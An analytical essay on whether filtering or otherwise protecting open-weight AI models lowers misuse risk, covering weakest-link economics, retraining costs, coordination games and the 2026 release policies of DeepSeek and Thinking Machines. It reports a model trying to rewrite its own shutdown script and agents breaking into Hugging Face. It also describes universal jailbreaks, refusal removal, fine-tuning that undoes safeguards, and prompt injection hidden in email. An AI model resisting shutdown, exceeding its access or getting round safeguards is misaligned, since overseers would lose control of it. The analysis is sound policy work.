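Suppose an attacker can choose among several models. Model $i$ has a dangerous capability $D_i$, which is its score out of 100 on some test of hacking or biology once any protection is gone. Getting rid of the protection takes money, data and skill. To compare this circumvention cost with capability, let $c_i$ be the number of points the attacker would give up to avoid the work. For an unprotected model, $c_i$ is close to zero. The attacker takes the model with the highest $D_i-c_i$ and so gets

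$$V=\max_i\,(D_i-c_i).$$

Now suppose one developer protects its model, which has capability $D_P$ and circumvention cost $c$, while the best unprotected model has capability $D_U$. The protection lowers $V$ by

$$\min\big(c,\ \max(0,\ D_P-D_U)\big).$$

The reduction is therefore the score lost by circumventing the protection or the protected model's lead over the best unprotected model, whichever is smaller. If the protected model has no lead, the reduction is zero. The table shows the reduction when the best unprotected model scores 60.

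| The protected model | Its capability without protection | What the attacker gets if nobody protects it | With weak protection ($c=5$) | With strong protection ($c=30$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | 80 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Ties | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Trails | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

When the leading model has strong protection, restoring it would leave an attacker with the equivalent of 50 points, so the attacker uses the 60-point rival instead. The danger falls by 20 points rather than 30, because protection beyond the size of the lead adds nothing. Moonshot's filter, for example, lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit score by 9.5 points, although the unfiltered version led DeepSeek's model by only 4.8.

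Circumventing the protection is also harder for some attackers than for others. An intelligence agency with its own data center may have little trouble, while someone with a laptop cannot retrain a model with trillions of parameters. The same release can therefore deny a capability to some attackers but not others.

The comparison should also include closed models and the effort needed to get past their safeguards, which can be weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it turned up hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. An attacker who can keep using one has less need of any open model, protected or not, though the company can fix the jailbreak or close the attacker's account.

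### The lowest dike

Economists have studied this kind of problem since Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying round island where each landowner builds the dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so if $s_i$ is the height of each dike, everyone on the island has the same protection:

$$S=\min_i s_i.$$

Hirshleifer called this kind of flood protection a weakest-link public good because raising any dike except the lowest does nothing. Contributions to ordinary public goods add up, while for best-shot goods only the largest contribution counts, as when several missile-defense batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

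An attacker who can choose freely among models will pick the most dangerous one available. Protecting a model therefore doesn't reduce the harm such an attacker can do if an unprotected rival is at least as dangerous.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic that people would voluntarily provide weakest-link goods. Landowners who neglect their dikes cannot rely on their neighbors' work, because water coming through the gap will flood their own land too. Most of the harm from an open-weight model falls on strangers, so its developer has much less reason to protect the model.

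Developers cannot recall published weights to fix a weak safeguard, as landowners can raise a low dike next year. The minimum level of protection is therefore the lowest among all models ever published. If all developers began protecting their models tomorrow, attackers would still have the best of today's unprotected ones, and protection would start to matter only as new models surpassed those.

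### How good the unprotected models are

GLM-5.2, an unprotected model that Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both, according to The Next Web.

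GLM-5.2's refusals were a small obstacle to misuse. It refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten exploit-development tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on misuse, because it tested the model with its refusals in place.

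Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 about six weeks later. K3 scored 32% on the exploit test by UK AISI and CAISI, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, NIST reports. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

The two institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so these results apply to small, badly protected companies more than to banks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

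GLM-5.3, which came out at the end of August, was far more capable. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders in April. An open model protected against use in hacking would now have to be more capable than GLM-5.3 for its protection to deny attackers anything.

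By October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, despite its good test results. Blanco takes this point from Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. It also suggests that the danger grows more slowly than the test scores. But a month is not long, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with its developer.

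In biology, the best open models are practically tied. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 other open models on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Beam scored 61%, GLM-5.2 60.7%, and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max 60% each. If Reflection had filtered all of this knowledge out of Beam, the best score available from an open model would have fallen by 0.3 percentage points.

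All 13 models in the comparison beat the 31% that Reflection uses as a reference for human experts, and the lowest score was 48.3%. The models included gpt-oss-120b, whose score is consistent with Casper and colleagues' view that the model's biology filter failed.

A model that can answer such questions cannot necessarily enable a novice to make a weapon. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. A specialist gave nine of the Beam plans and eight of the Kimi plans a score of zero. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material help.

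That conclusion is stronger than the trial can support. One Kimi user scored 56, which is hard to dismiss in a group of ten. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi but not measure how much either helped. Reflection rated the biological risk of releasing Beam as limited, partly because comparable models were already available.

### A head start of some weeks

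Protecting the most capable open-weight model keeps its most dangerous abilities from attackers until an unprotected rival catches up. Suppose the model leads by 20 points on a scale of dangerous ability and its rivals gain five points a month. With strong protection, the reduction in danger starts at 20 points and shrinks to zero over four months, averaging ten points over that period. Perfect protection would not improve on this, because after four months attackers could use an unprotected model that is just as capable.

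Leads among open models were shorter than that in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking for about six weeks, until Kimi K3's weights came out in late July, and K3 then led for about a month. If Z.ai had protected GLM-5.2 perfectly, attackers would have lost those six weeks of use, but they would still have had the next-best open model.

Even a short head start can be valuable in hacking, because defenders can use it to fix software. The best evidence comes from a closed model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders given access to it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 was released months later. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

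This evidence only partly applies to a filtered open model. Anthropic's partners had the dangerous capability themselves and could use it to look for security flaws. An open model whose developer removed the hacking skill doesn't give defenders that tool. They have to look for flaws with closed models, and the filter only gives them more time.

Z.ai gained some time by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, without protecting the model. That may be enough time to fix a few urgent flaws but not to get the fixes installed everywhere. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can.

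Preparing for biological threats would require a much longer delay, because stockpiling protective equipment, developing vaccines and improving the screening of DNA orders can take years. A six-week delay would hardly help, and in November 2026 the leading open models were too close in capability for protecting one of them to provide even that.

### When the attacker does not pick the best model

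Someone who tries to misuse a model on impulse may use whichever one is already on their computer, and may give up if that model is protected. This is plausible, but no published study seems to have examined how people who misuse open models choose them.

Finding an unprotected model also takes little effort, since Hugging Face has thousands with refusals already removed. People who give up after one refusal are probably not the most dangerous attackers. In biology especially, someone who won't spend an evening looking for an unprotected model is unlikely to complete months of laboratory work. Webster argues that the threat depends on the user's expertise and resources as well as on the model.

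Price may matter to attackers as much as capability. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weaker of the two. A criminal who wants to try thousands of poorly defended targets may well prefer the cheaper model. Protecting a cheap model could therefore reduce misuse even if a more capable, more expensive one remains unprotected. However, these prices come from tests, which don't show which models criminals actually choose.

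In some attacks, the victim chooses the model. If a business lets an AI agent read its email and open its files, an attacker can send a message with hidden instructions for the agent. Publicly known attacks of this kind never succeeded against GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, but the model withstood fewer rounds of specially designed attacks than American closed models did. Agents can also cause harm without any attacker, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

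If the business runs an agent that is poor at hacking, the agent is less useful to an attacker who takes control of it and less dangerous if it misbehaves on its own. The attacker cannot replace it with GLM-5.3. Each business that installs a protected model reduces the danger a little, whatever other businesses use, so this part is an ordinary public good in Hirshleifer's sense, not a weakest-link one. This benefit is probably the best reason for a developer to filter hacking data from a model that is not the leading one. But nobody has tested whether filtered agents do less damage in practice, and filtering biology data would make little difference here.

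This benefit extends to models derived from the protected one. If Alibaba had filtered a subject out of Qwen's training data, most of the 170,000 or more models derived from Qwen would probably lack it too, because their makers were training them for other things. O'Brien and colleagues found that long fine-tuning on harmless data does not restore biology knowledge that was filtered out. They used fairly small models, though, and nobody seems to have checked the derivatives of a large commercial one. An attacker who is free to choose can still start from a different family of models.

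### What other developers and researchers gain

One protected release may also lead to others. A company that worries filtering would drive away users or weaken its model can look at gpt-oss, which kept its users, or at Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did well at coding. In the weakest-link case, protecting a model that isn't the leading one achieves little directly, so most of the long-run value of acting alone would come from other companies following the example.

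There is little evidence of imitation so far. Tencent launched Hy4 less than two weeks after Moonshot announced its filter, too soon to have copied it. Reflection removed pornography and sensitive personal information from Beam's training data but did not filter specifically for weapons knowledge. It says future filtering will be tailored to individual harms, which would make it another developer of protected models, but it does not cite any other company's release as the reason.

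Researchers benefit from having a model's weights. AISI says that some safety research requires them, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. With Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, for example, researchers could measure how much effort it takes to circumvent a commercial model's protections.

Outsiders can't measure how much Moonshot's filter removed, though, because the company released only the filtered model. Releasing an unfiltered version would defeat the filter's purpose. A developer could avoid this problem by training two small models, identical except for the filter, and releasing both. The small unfiltered model would add little danger as long as better unprotected models were available.

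### How protection ages

Protection weakens over time even if nobody finds a flaw in it, because retraining gets cheaper. Repeating the longest harmful retraining in *Deep Ignorance* would cost roughly $200 in computing.

The estimate of $200 is, if anything, high for a single run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to

$$6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(3\times10^{8})\approx1.2\times10^{19}$$

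operations for 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens. An Nvidia H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed would need about nine hours. At $3 an hour, that is less than $30. The other $170 would pay for inefficient software or a few failed attempts.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year, and that better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. If both trends apply to retraining, its cost falls by a factor of $1.4\times3=4.2$ each year. To keep protection out of reach of an attacker with a budget $B$ for $t$ years, the circumvention cost today must be at least

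$$C=B\,r^{t},$$

where $r$ is the yearly factor by which the cost falls. The table applies this to an attacker with $10,000 and a target of three years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Fall over three years | What a $200 job costs after three years | Circumvention cost needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware only) | 2.7-fold | $73 | about $27,000 |
| 4.2-fold (hardware and methods) | 74-fold | $2.70 | about $740,000 |

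If costs fall at the faster rate, removing a safeguard would need to cost roughly $700,000 today, about 3,700 times the estimate for *Deep Ignorance*. With hardware progress alone, it would need to cost about 137 times that estimate. Several assumptions behind these figures are questionable.

The $200 attack failed because the filtered models resisted retraining, so a full recovery would cost more. The figure also excludes the cost of the data, which is probably the larger expense. Cheaper processors do not make expert material on dangerous biology easier to collect. AI may, but a model that could write the missing material would already have the knowledge the attacker wants.

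The 4.2-fold decline probably overstates how fast the cost of retraining falls. The threefold improvement in methods applies to new models trained from scratch, and part of it comes from better designs. An attacker who retrains a 2026 model cannot benefit from later designs, though more efficient fine-tuning would still lower the cost. If the cost halved each year, the safeguard would need to cost $80,000 to remove today.

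Larger models cost more to retrain, but nobody has published a measurement of how circumvention cost grows with model size. Kimi K3 is roughly 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so if the cost grew in proportion to parameter count, retraining a filtered model as large as K3 would cost about $80,000 today. After three years, the cost would fall to $29,000 with hardware progress alone and $1,100 with the faster decline.

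However, many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for each token, so retraining it on 300 million tokens would take just 3.4 times as much computing as in *Deep Ignorance*. The attacker would still need enough processors to hold all 501 billion. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which would shorten retraining, but Roland and colleagues found that filtering leaves larger models further behind on the removed subject, which might lengthen it.

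A budget of $10,000 is also an arbitrary threshold. A group that can pay for a laboratory and skilled staff will not give up over a $10,000 computing bill, and many of the people who would give up lack the skill to use the capabilities they would gain by retraining the model. The skill needed for retraining is becoming less of a barrier as AI agents take over the engineering.

The cost of training a replacement limits how much any protection can achieve, because an attacker can train a new model if that costs less than removing the safeguard. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train today. If that cost falls 4.2-fold each year, an equally good model would cost less than $100,000 in a little over three years and less than $10,000 in about five. With hardware progress alone, the fall to $100,000 would take almost 14 years.

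If a developer acts alone, though, rivals catch up long before cheaper retraining becomes a problem. Over the six weeks that GLM-5.2 led in hacking, even the 4.2-fold yearly decline would have cut the cost of retraining by only about 15%. Protection that lasts three years is not worth much more than protection that lasts six weeks unless the models that catch up are protected too.

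## Whether developers can coordinate without a law

A developer benefits more from protecting its model if its rivals protect theirs too. Developers might be able to arrange this without waiting for a government to require it.

Developers coordinate when each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. They can sign an agreement, adopt a common standard, or announce that they will protect their models as long as others do. But several developers can also make the same choice separately because they are responding to the same circumstances. A developer's decision to protect its model is coordinated only if it would have decided differently had it expected its rivals to leave theirs unprotected. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss in 2025, when hardly any other open-weight developer protected its models, so its choice can't have depended on theirs.

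Coordination could get developers to accept a disadvantage that none of them would accept alone. But it is more fragile than separate choices, because one developer backing out gives the others a reason to follow.

### Payoffs for two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally good open-weight models. Each earns 100 points if neither protects its model. If only one protects its model, it loses some business to the other. If both do, customers have no reason to switch, and each developer gains 10 points because a catastrophe that would lead to lawsuits or a ban on open weights becomes less likely. Protecting only one model brings no such gain, because attackers would use the other.

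In the first table, a developer that protects its model alone loses 40 points of business.

| Costly protection | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | A 110, B 110 | A 60, B 140 |
| A does not protect | A 140, B 60 | A 100, B 100 |

Developer A earns more by leaving its model unprotected, whatever developer B does. If B protects its model, A earns 140 without protection and 110 with it. If B does not, A earns 100 without protection and 60 with it. B faces the same choice, so both leave their models unprotected and earn 100, although each would earn 110 if both protected them. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to protect does not solve it, because each developer gains by breaking the promise.

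In the next table, protecting alone costs only 4 points.

| Cheap protection | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | A 110, B 110 | A 96, B 104 |
| A does not protect | A 104, B 96 | A 100, B 100 |

If B protects, A now earns more by protecting too (110 rather than 104). If B doesn't protect, A still earns more by not protecting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is stable for both developers to protect or for neither to, and they can reach the better outcome, where both protect, if they trust each other enough.

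The amount of trust they need is easy to work out. Let $L$ be what a developer loses by protecting, $g$ the gain to each if everyone protects, and $p$ the probability that everyone else will. Protecting is worthwhile when

$$p\,g>L.$$

With cheap protection, A must think B more than 40% likely to protect. With costly protection, even certainty is not enough.

Trust becomes harder to maintain as the number of developers grows. If A has nine rivals and each is 90% likely to protect its model, independently of the others, the chance that all nine will do so is only 39%, just short of the 40% A needs. More than nine companies now publish capable open-weight models.

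Fine-tuning resistance, as of 2026, puts developers in a prisoner's dilemma because it makes the model noticeably worse for nearly every customer. Filtering out biology puts them in a stag hunt at worst, because it has so little downside that a developer with any reason of its own to filter will do so regardless of what its rivals plan. Filtering out hacking could create either situation, depending on how strict the filter is.

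The 10-point gain is the least well-supported number in the tables. It may be too high, because most of the harm from misuse falls on people other than the developers, and today's unprotected models will remain available. If the gain is only 2 points, protection that burdens developers only slightly also becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Developers also meet more than once. Suppose they both protect at first, and each will stop for good if the other releases an unprotected model. Under the costly table, A gains 30 points in the round when it breaks the arrangement and loses 10 in every later round. If A values each round at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, keeping the arrangement pays when

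$$\frac{10\,\delta}{1-\delta}\geq 30,\quad\text{so}\quad \delta\geq 0.75.$$

A company that releases several models a year could easily be that patient. But users of open models change favorites so quickly that a developer might never win back the users it lost in one round. Cheating is also hard to spot, because outsiders cannot see the training data. And the punishment is to release more unprotected models, which nobody can recall afterward.

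### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of this kind of pressure is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability $s$. Each team also has a level of enmity $e$ toward the others. A team with $e = 0$ does not care who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

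When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, $\Delta$. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$, which is then its chance of a good result. If it lets the leader win, the result is worth $(1-e)s$ to it. It therefore stays behind as long as $s-\Delta\leq(1-e)s$, and the safest level the leader can afford is

$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

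With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. More teams and more enmity can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information can too, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to take risks.

This is bad news for open-weight developers, who watch each other's scores on public tests and rarely lead for more than a few weeks. But the model assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by a full unit. If it reduces capability by only a fraction $k$ of a unit, the safety level becomes $s=\min(1,\Delta/(ke))$. At $k=0.1$, the lead of 0.1 that previously allowed a safety level of 0.2 is more than enough for full safety. The race argument is therefore strong for fine-tuning resistance but weak for a biology filter that takes away little capability.

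The model differs from the open-weight market in two other ways, which have opposite effects on the incentive to take precautions. The market has no finishing line and no single winner, so a developer loses less by coming second. But a disaster in the model ruins the team that caused it, while a developer of open weights may suffer very little from an attack on somebody else.

### DeepSeek's release policy

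A developer can also adopt its own rule that accounts for its rivals. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy summary on when it would release weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the document was described as China's first frontier AI risk policy specifically for open weights.

DeepSeek approves its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately. Before it publishes a model, it tests the model without its server-side filters. In a recent evaluation, the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

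The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that, in each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek then compares the model with other companies' models and places it in one of three tiers.

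| Tier | The model's capability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Comparison with fixed red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
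| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), a model's overall ability does not affect its tier. A model that is mediocre at most things but unusually good at virology would still face the stricter conditions for biology.

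DeepSeek's risk management policy does not oblige it to build protection into any model. But if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Knowledge removal could therefore let DeepSeek publish a model it would otherwise have to withhold.

Much depends on DeepSeek's own judgment, because it relies on experts instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts may attend by invitation. The company requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent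 of those that manage releases, but some committee members will be responsible for products that need the model they are judging.

Removing the server filters is also a fairly mild test, because the model keeps its refusal training, which OpenAI undid before testing gpt-oss.

The document disappeared from DeepSeek's website the next day. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from a Shanghai news site, noted the removal on December 4 and described the policy from copies that users had saved. DeepSeek does not seem to have explained the removal by December 5, when ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current and didn't mention that it had been taken down. The company may have withdrawn the policy, started revising it or simply moved the file. Until it says which, outsiders can't rely on these rules applying to its next release.

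### How Thinking Machines decided on Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company, also compared its model with rival models before publishing the weights. It released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, and a smaller version on July 15, 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the decision to release the weights depended mainly on whether they would add material risk beyond what existing open models posed.

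Thinking Machines tested both models for dangerous knowledge and skills and gave four outside organizations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the dangerous-capability tests, and these versions remained comparable to other open models.

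Inkling was a fairly easy case because it is unlikely to have given attackers any new hacking ability. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that it scores 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line skill, compared with 82.7% for Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Command-line skill is only a rough guide to hacking ability, but the gap is wide.

Thinking Machines called the finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its accessibility, or the ease of customizing it would make harmful capabilities easier to use. Comparing scores alone can miss these risks, because a model that is no more dangerous than its rivals can still be much cheaper or simpler to misuse. But every consideration favored release, so the Inkling decision doesn't show whether the company would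 hold back a model that passed the comparison but failed on something else. Thinking Machines plans to set conditions for stopping a release but has not yet done so.

Thinking Machines also wants to know whether defenders are ready. It proposes widening access in stages, from monitored use to hosted fine-tuning, and publishing the weights only when the evidence supports it. The company sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial reason to favor that stage. Özcan and colleagues also recommend tiered release, along with investment in safeguards and society's preparedness.

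### When a rival moves the reference level

A marginal-risk rule permits a release if the model adds little to the danger that existing models already pose. Thinking Machines mostly applied such a rule to Inkling, and DeepSeek's L1 tier works the same way. Once one developer releases an unprotected model, the rule requires less protection from every developer that follows.

Suppose DeepSeek has two unreleased models that score 70 and 85 on a hacking test, and that its experts put the red line at 75. The table shows which of DeepSeek's tiers each model falls into as other companies release their own models.

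| What happens | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier of the 70-point model | Tier of the 85-point model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| A rival publishes an unprotected model that scores 72 | 72 | 80 | L1 | L3 |
| A closed developer improves its best model | 72 | 90 | L1 | L2 |
| A rival publishes an unprotected model that scores 86 | 86 | 90 | L1 | L1 |

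The 85-point model remains just as dangerous throughout, and it is still 10 points over the red line. At the start, DeepSeek could have published it only with a documented margin below that line, but by the end it needs only an ordinary assessment. DeepSeek would have followed its policy the whole time, while a less careful company determined what DeepSeek could release.

Withholding a model that scores 85 points hardly hinders an attacker who would choose the 86-point model anyway. For such attackers, the rule is correct when applied to each release separately.

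It does worse over a series of releases, because small increases add up. If developers treat 3 points as immaterial, five successive releases can raise the danger by 15 points. DeepSeek's tiers guard against this better than Thinking Machines' reasoning does, because a model that only equals the strongest open one counts as L2. But the tiers also give developers a reason to let a rival release first. The lead among open models changes so often that a company with an L2 model could wait a few weeks for a rival to publish something stronger, then release its own as L1.

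DeepSeek's tiers would work much better if every capable developer adopted them. Some developer would still have to go first and have its model compared with the red lines and reviewed by the committee. The others could relax their checks only after a model had passed. Even one developer outside the arrangement would undermine it, because its unchecked releases would raise the reference level. Developers are therefore back in a stag hunt, where each one's restraint is worthwhile only if the others also show restraint.

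The same mechanism gives the leading developer another reason to protect its model. If Moonshot filters the strongest open model and the filter holds, the reference level for hacking stays lower, and everyone who uses a marginal-risk rule must meet a stricter standard. This works only if developers measure the protected model by what an attacker could get from it after a reasonable amount of retraining. Protection doesn't lower the level if they count everything an unlimited budget could restore, and if they test the model only as released, a flimsy safeguard counts as much as a durable one.

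### Fixed red lines

One reply is that a developer should compare its model with a fixed limit instead of with its rivals. DeepSeek took its red lines from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, the framework sets five red lines across the four risk areas and defines them by where people use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which capability makes the harm possible. For example, a limit might concern whether a model lets people without specialist training complete a crucial step toward a biological weapon, which doesn't depend on what other companies release.

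Fixed red lines would stop the slide shown in the table, but DeepSeek applies them only from L2 upward. A model that falls into L1 because a rival overtook it is never checked against them. DeepSeek could close this gap by retraining each model, whatever its tier, and then checking it against the red lines.

Closing the gap would bring back the original problem. A developer that keeps to a fixed line after a rival has crossed it loses customers, while attackers use the rival's model. It would then have a strong incentive to conclude that its own model falls just below the line, and few people could contradict it because there are no numerical limits and the margin is unpublished. If the line depends on what a model enables, a developer could also bring back marginal risk by arguing that its model enables nothing new when an equally dangerous one is already free.

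A common set of red lines may still help developers coordinate, even if no company promises to respect them. In a stag hunt, each developer needs to know what the others would count as protecting a model, and published red lines can give them a shared definition. A Chinese consultancy, Concordia AI, and a Chinese laboratory wrote this framework, so the Chinese developers who lead the market may accept it more readily than a standard from California. But Concordia AI also evaluates DeepSeek's models at the company's request, and rivals would have more reason to trust the arrangement if a different organization did the evaluations.

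### The autumn of 2026

Restraint spread among Chinese open-weight developers between October and early December. Moonshot and Tencent filtered hacking material, Alibaba announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of its advanced models, and DeepSeek published its policy.

There is little sign that the companies coordinated. None has announced an agreement or made its restraint conditional on another's, and they acted differently. DeepSeek's tiers depend on how capable other companies' models are, but not on whether those companies protect them. The companies could have a private understanding, which would leave no trace.

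DeepSeek is more likely than Tencent to have imitated Moonshot, because Tencent must have planned its filter before Moonshot announced one. DeepSeek had about six weeks after Moonshot's announcement, which was enough time to write 12 pages. DeepSeek's focus on the strongest open model also resembles Moonshot's stated wish not to push the frontier of hacking ability. But marginal risk was a familiar idea long before October, and Thinking Machines had used it in July.

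The Chinese government gave all four companies reason to be careful. In July, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to encourage open source but also warned about how fast AI was advancing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that in September China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, and a new version of a national safety framework came out. It also reported that experts had drafted AI laws by mid-October. Later that month it covered new export controls, which in Concordia AI's view would not end open-weight releases. A company that wanted to keep publishing weights could reasonably have concluded that some visible caution would help.

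Pressure from Beijing is the most likely explanation for the Chinese companies' slowdown, but the evidence is mostly timing. Webster notes that observers had been predicting a forced retreat from open models since January 2025, and the releases kept coming. Pressure from Beijing also can't explain why American developers slowed down in the same weeks. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI said in November it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Perhaps companies in both countries were reacting to how quickly their models had become good at hacking.

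If so, the developers were responding separately to the same conditions, and each will decide for itself when to stop. 刘 doubts that voluntary rules will hold once safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek could soon provide a test. Its policy calls for a statement with each future model that sets out the risks the company evaluated and its reasons for publishing. If the policy is still in force, the most relevant statement will be the one for a model that falls to L1 only because a rival released something more dangerous.

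## What a legal requirement could and could not do

A law could impose the same rule on DeepSeek and all its rivals at once, which no company's own policy can do. But governments have discussed several very different rules for open-weight models, and most would leave a protected model facing as much competition from unprotected ones as it does now.

### Four kinds of requirement

A law can require developers to test what their models can do before release, and perhaps to publish the results, but a testing requirement doesn't make them change the models. A company can comply even if the tests show that its model is excellent at hacking. Customers who dislike a filtered model can still download an unfiltered one that went through the same tests. Published results may help a careful developer slightly, since buyers can see which companies were careless.

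A law could cap dangerous capability by forbidding anyone to publish weights that score above a set level. If the cap were 70 points on a hacking test, a developer with an 85-point model would have to filter it or withhold the weights. Rivals covered by the law would face the same rule, so filtering would no longer drive customers to them. The law would change nothing for a developer whose model would score 60 without filtering, and that developer could still lose customers by filtering it.

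A duty to build in protection applies regardless of how the model scores. It removes the competitive penalty most directly, because every open-weight rival under the law must meet the same requirement. Closed models would still compete, and a security company could pay a closed developer for knowledge that protected open-weight models lack. Keeping such knowledge in closed models may be sensible, since their developers can check who their customers are. Open-weight companies would surely complain that the law was sending their customers to OpenAI and Anthropic.

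A ban on using certain models applies to customers. If it covered all unprotected models, a protected one would lose no law-abiding customers to them in the country that imposed the ban. A ban on Chinese models, by contrast, would take Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 away from American businesses, although their developers filtered both, and would leave every unprotected American model on the market.

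| Requirement | Does it remove the penalty on a protected release? | Does it reach attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | No | No, unless a bad result blocks the release |
| Ceiling on dangerous capability | Yes, for models that would otherwise exceed it | Yes, for future models, if the tests include retraining |
| Duty to build in protection | Yes, against every open-weight model the law covers | As far as the protection holds |
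| Ban on use | Only if the ban depends on protection, not nationality | No, because attackers ignore it |

A ceiling on model scores can become a duty to protect models, depending on how the regulator tests them. For example, three models might each score 85 without safeguards when the ceiling is 70.

| Safeguard | Score as released | Score after the regulator retrains the model | Result if tested as released | Result if tested after retraining |
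|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 15 | 85 | Pass | Fail |
| Weak filter | 65 | 82 | Pass | Fail |
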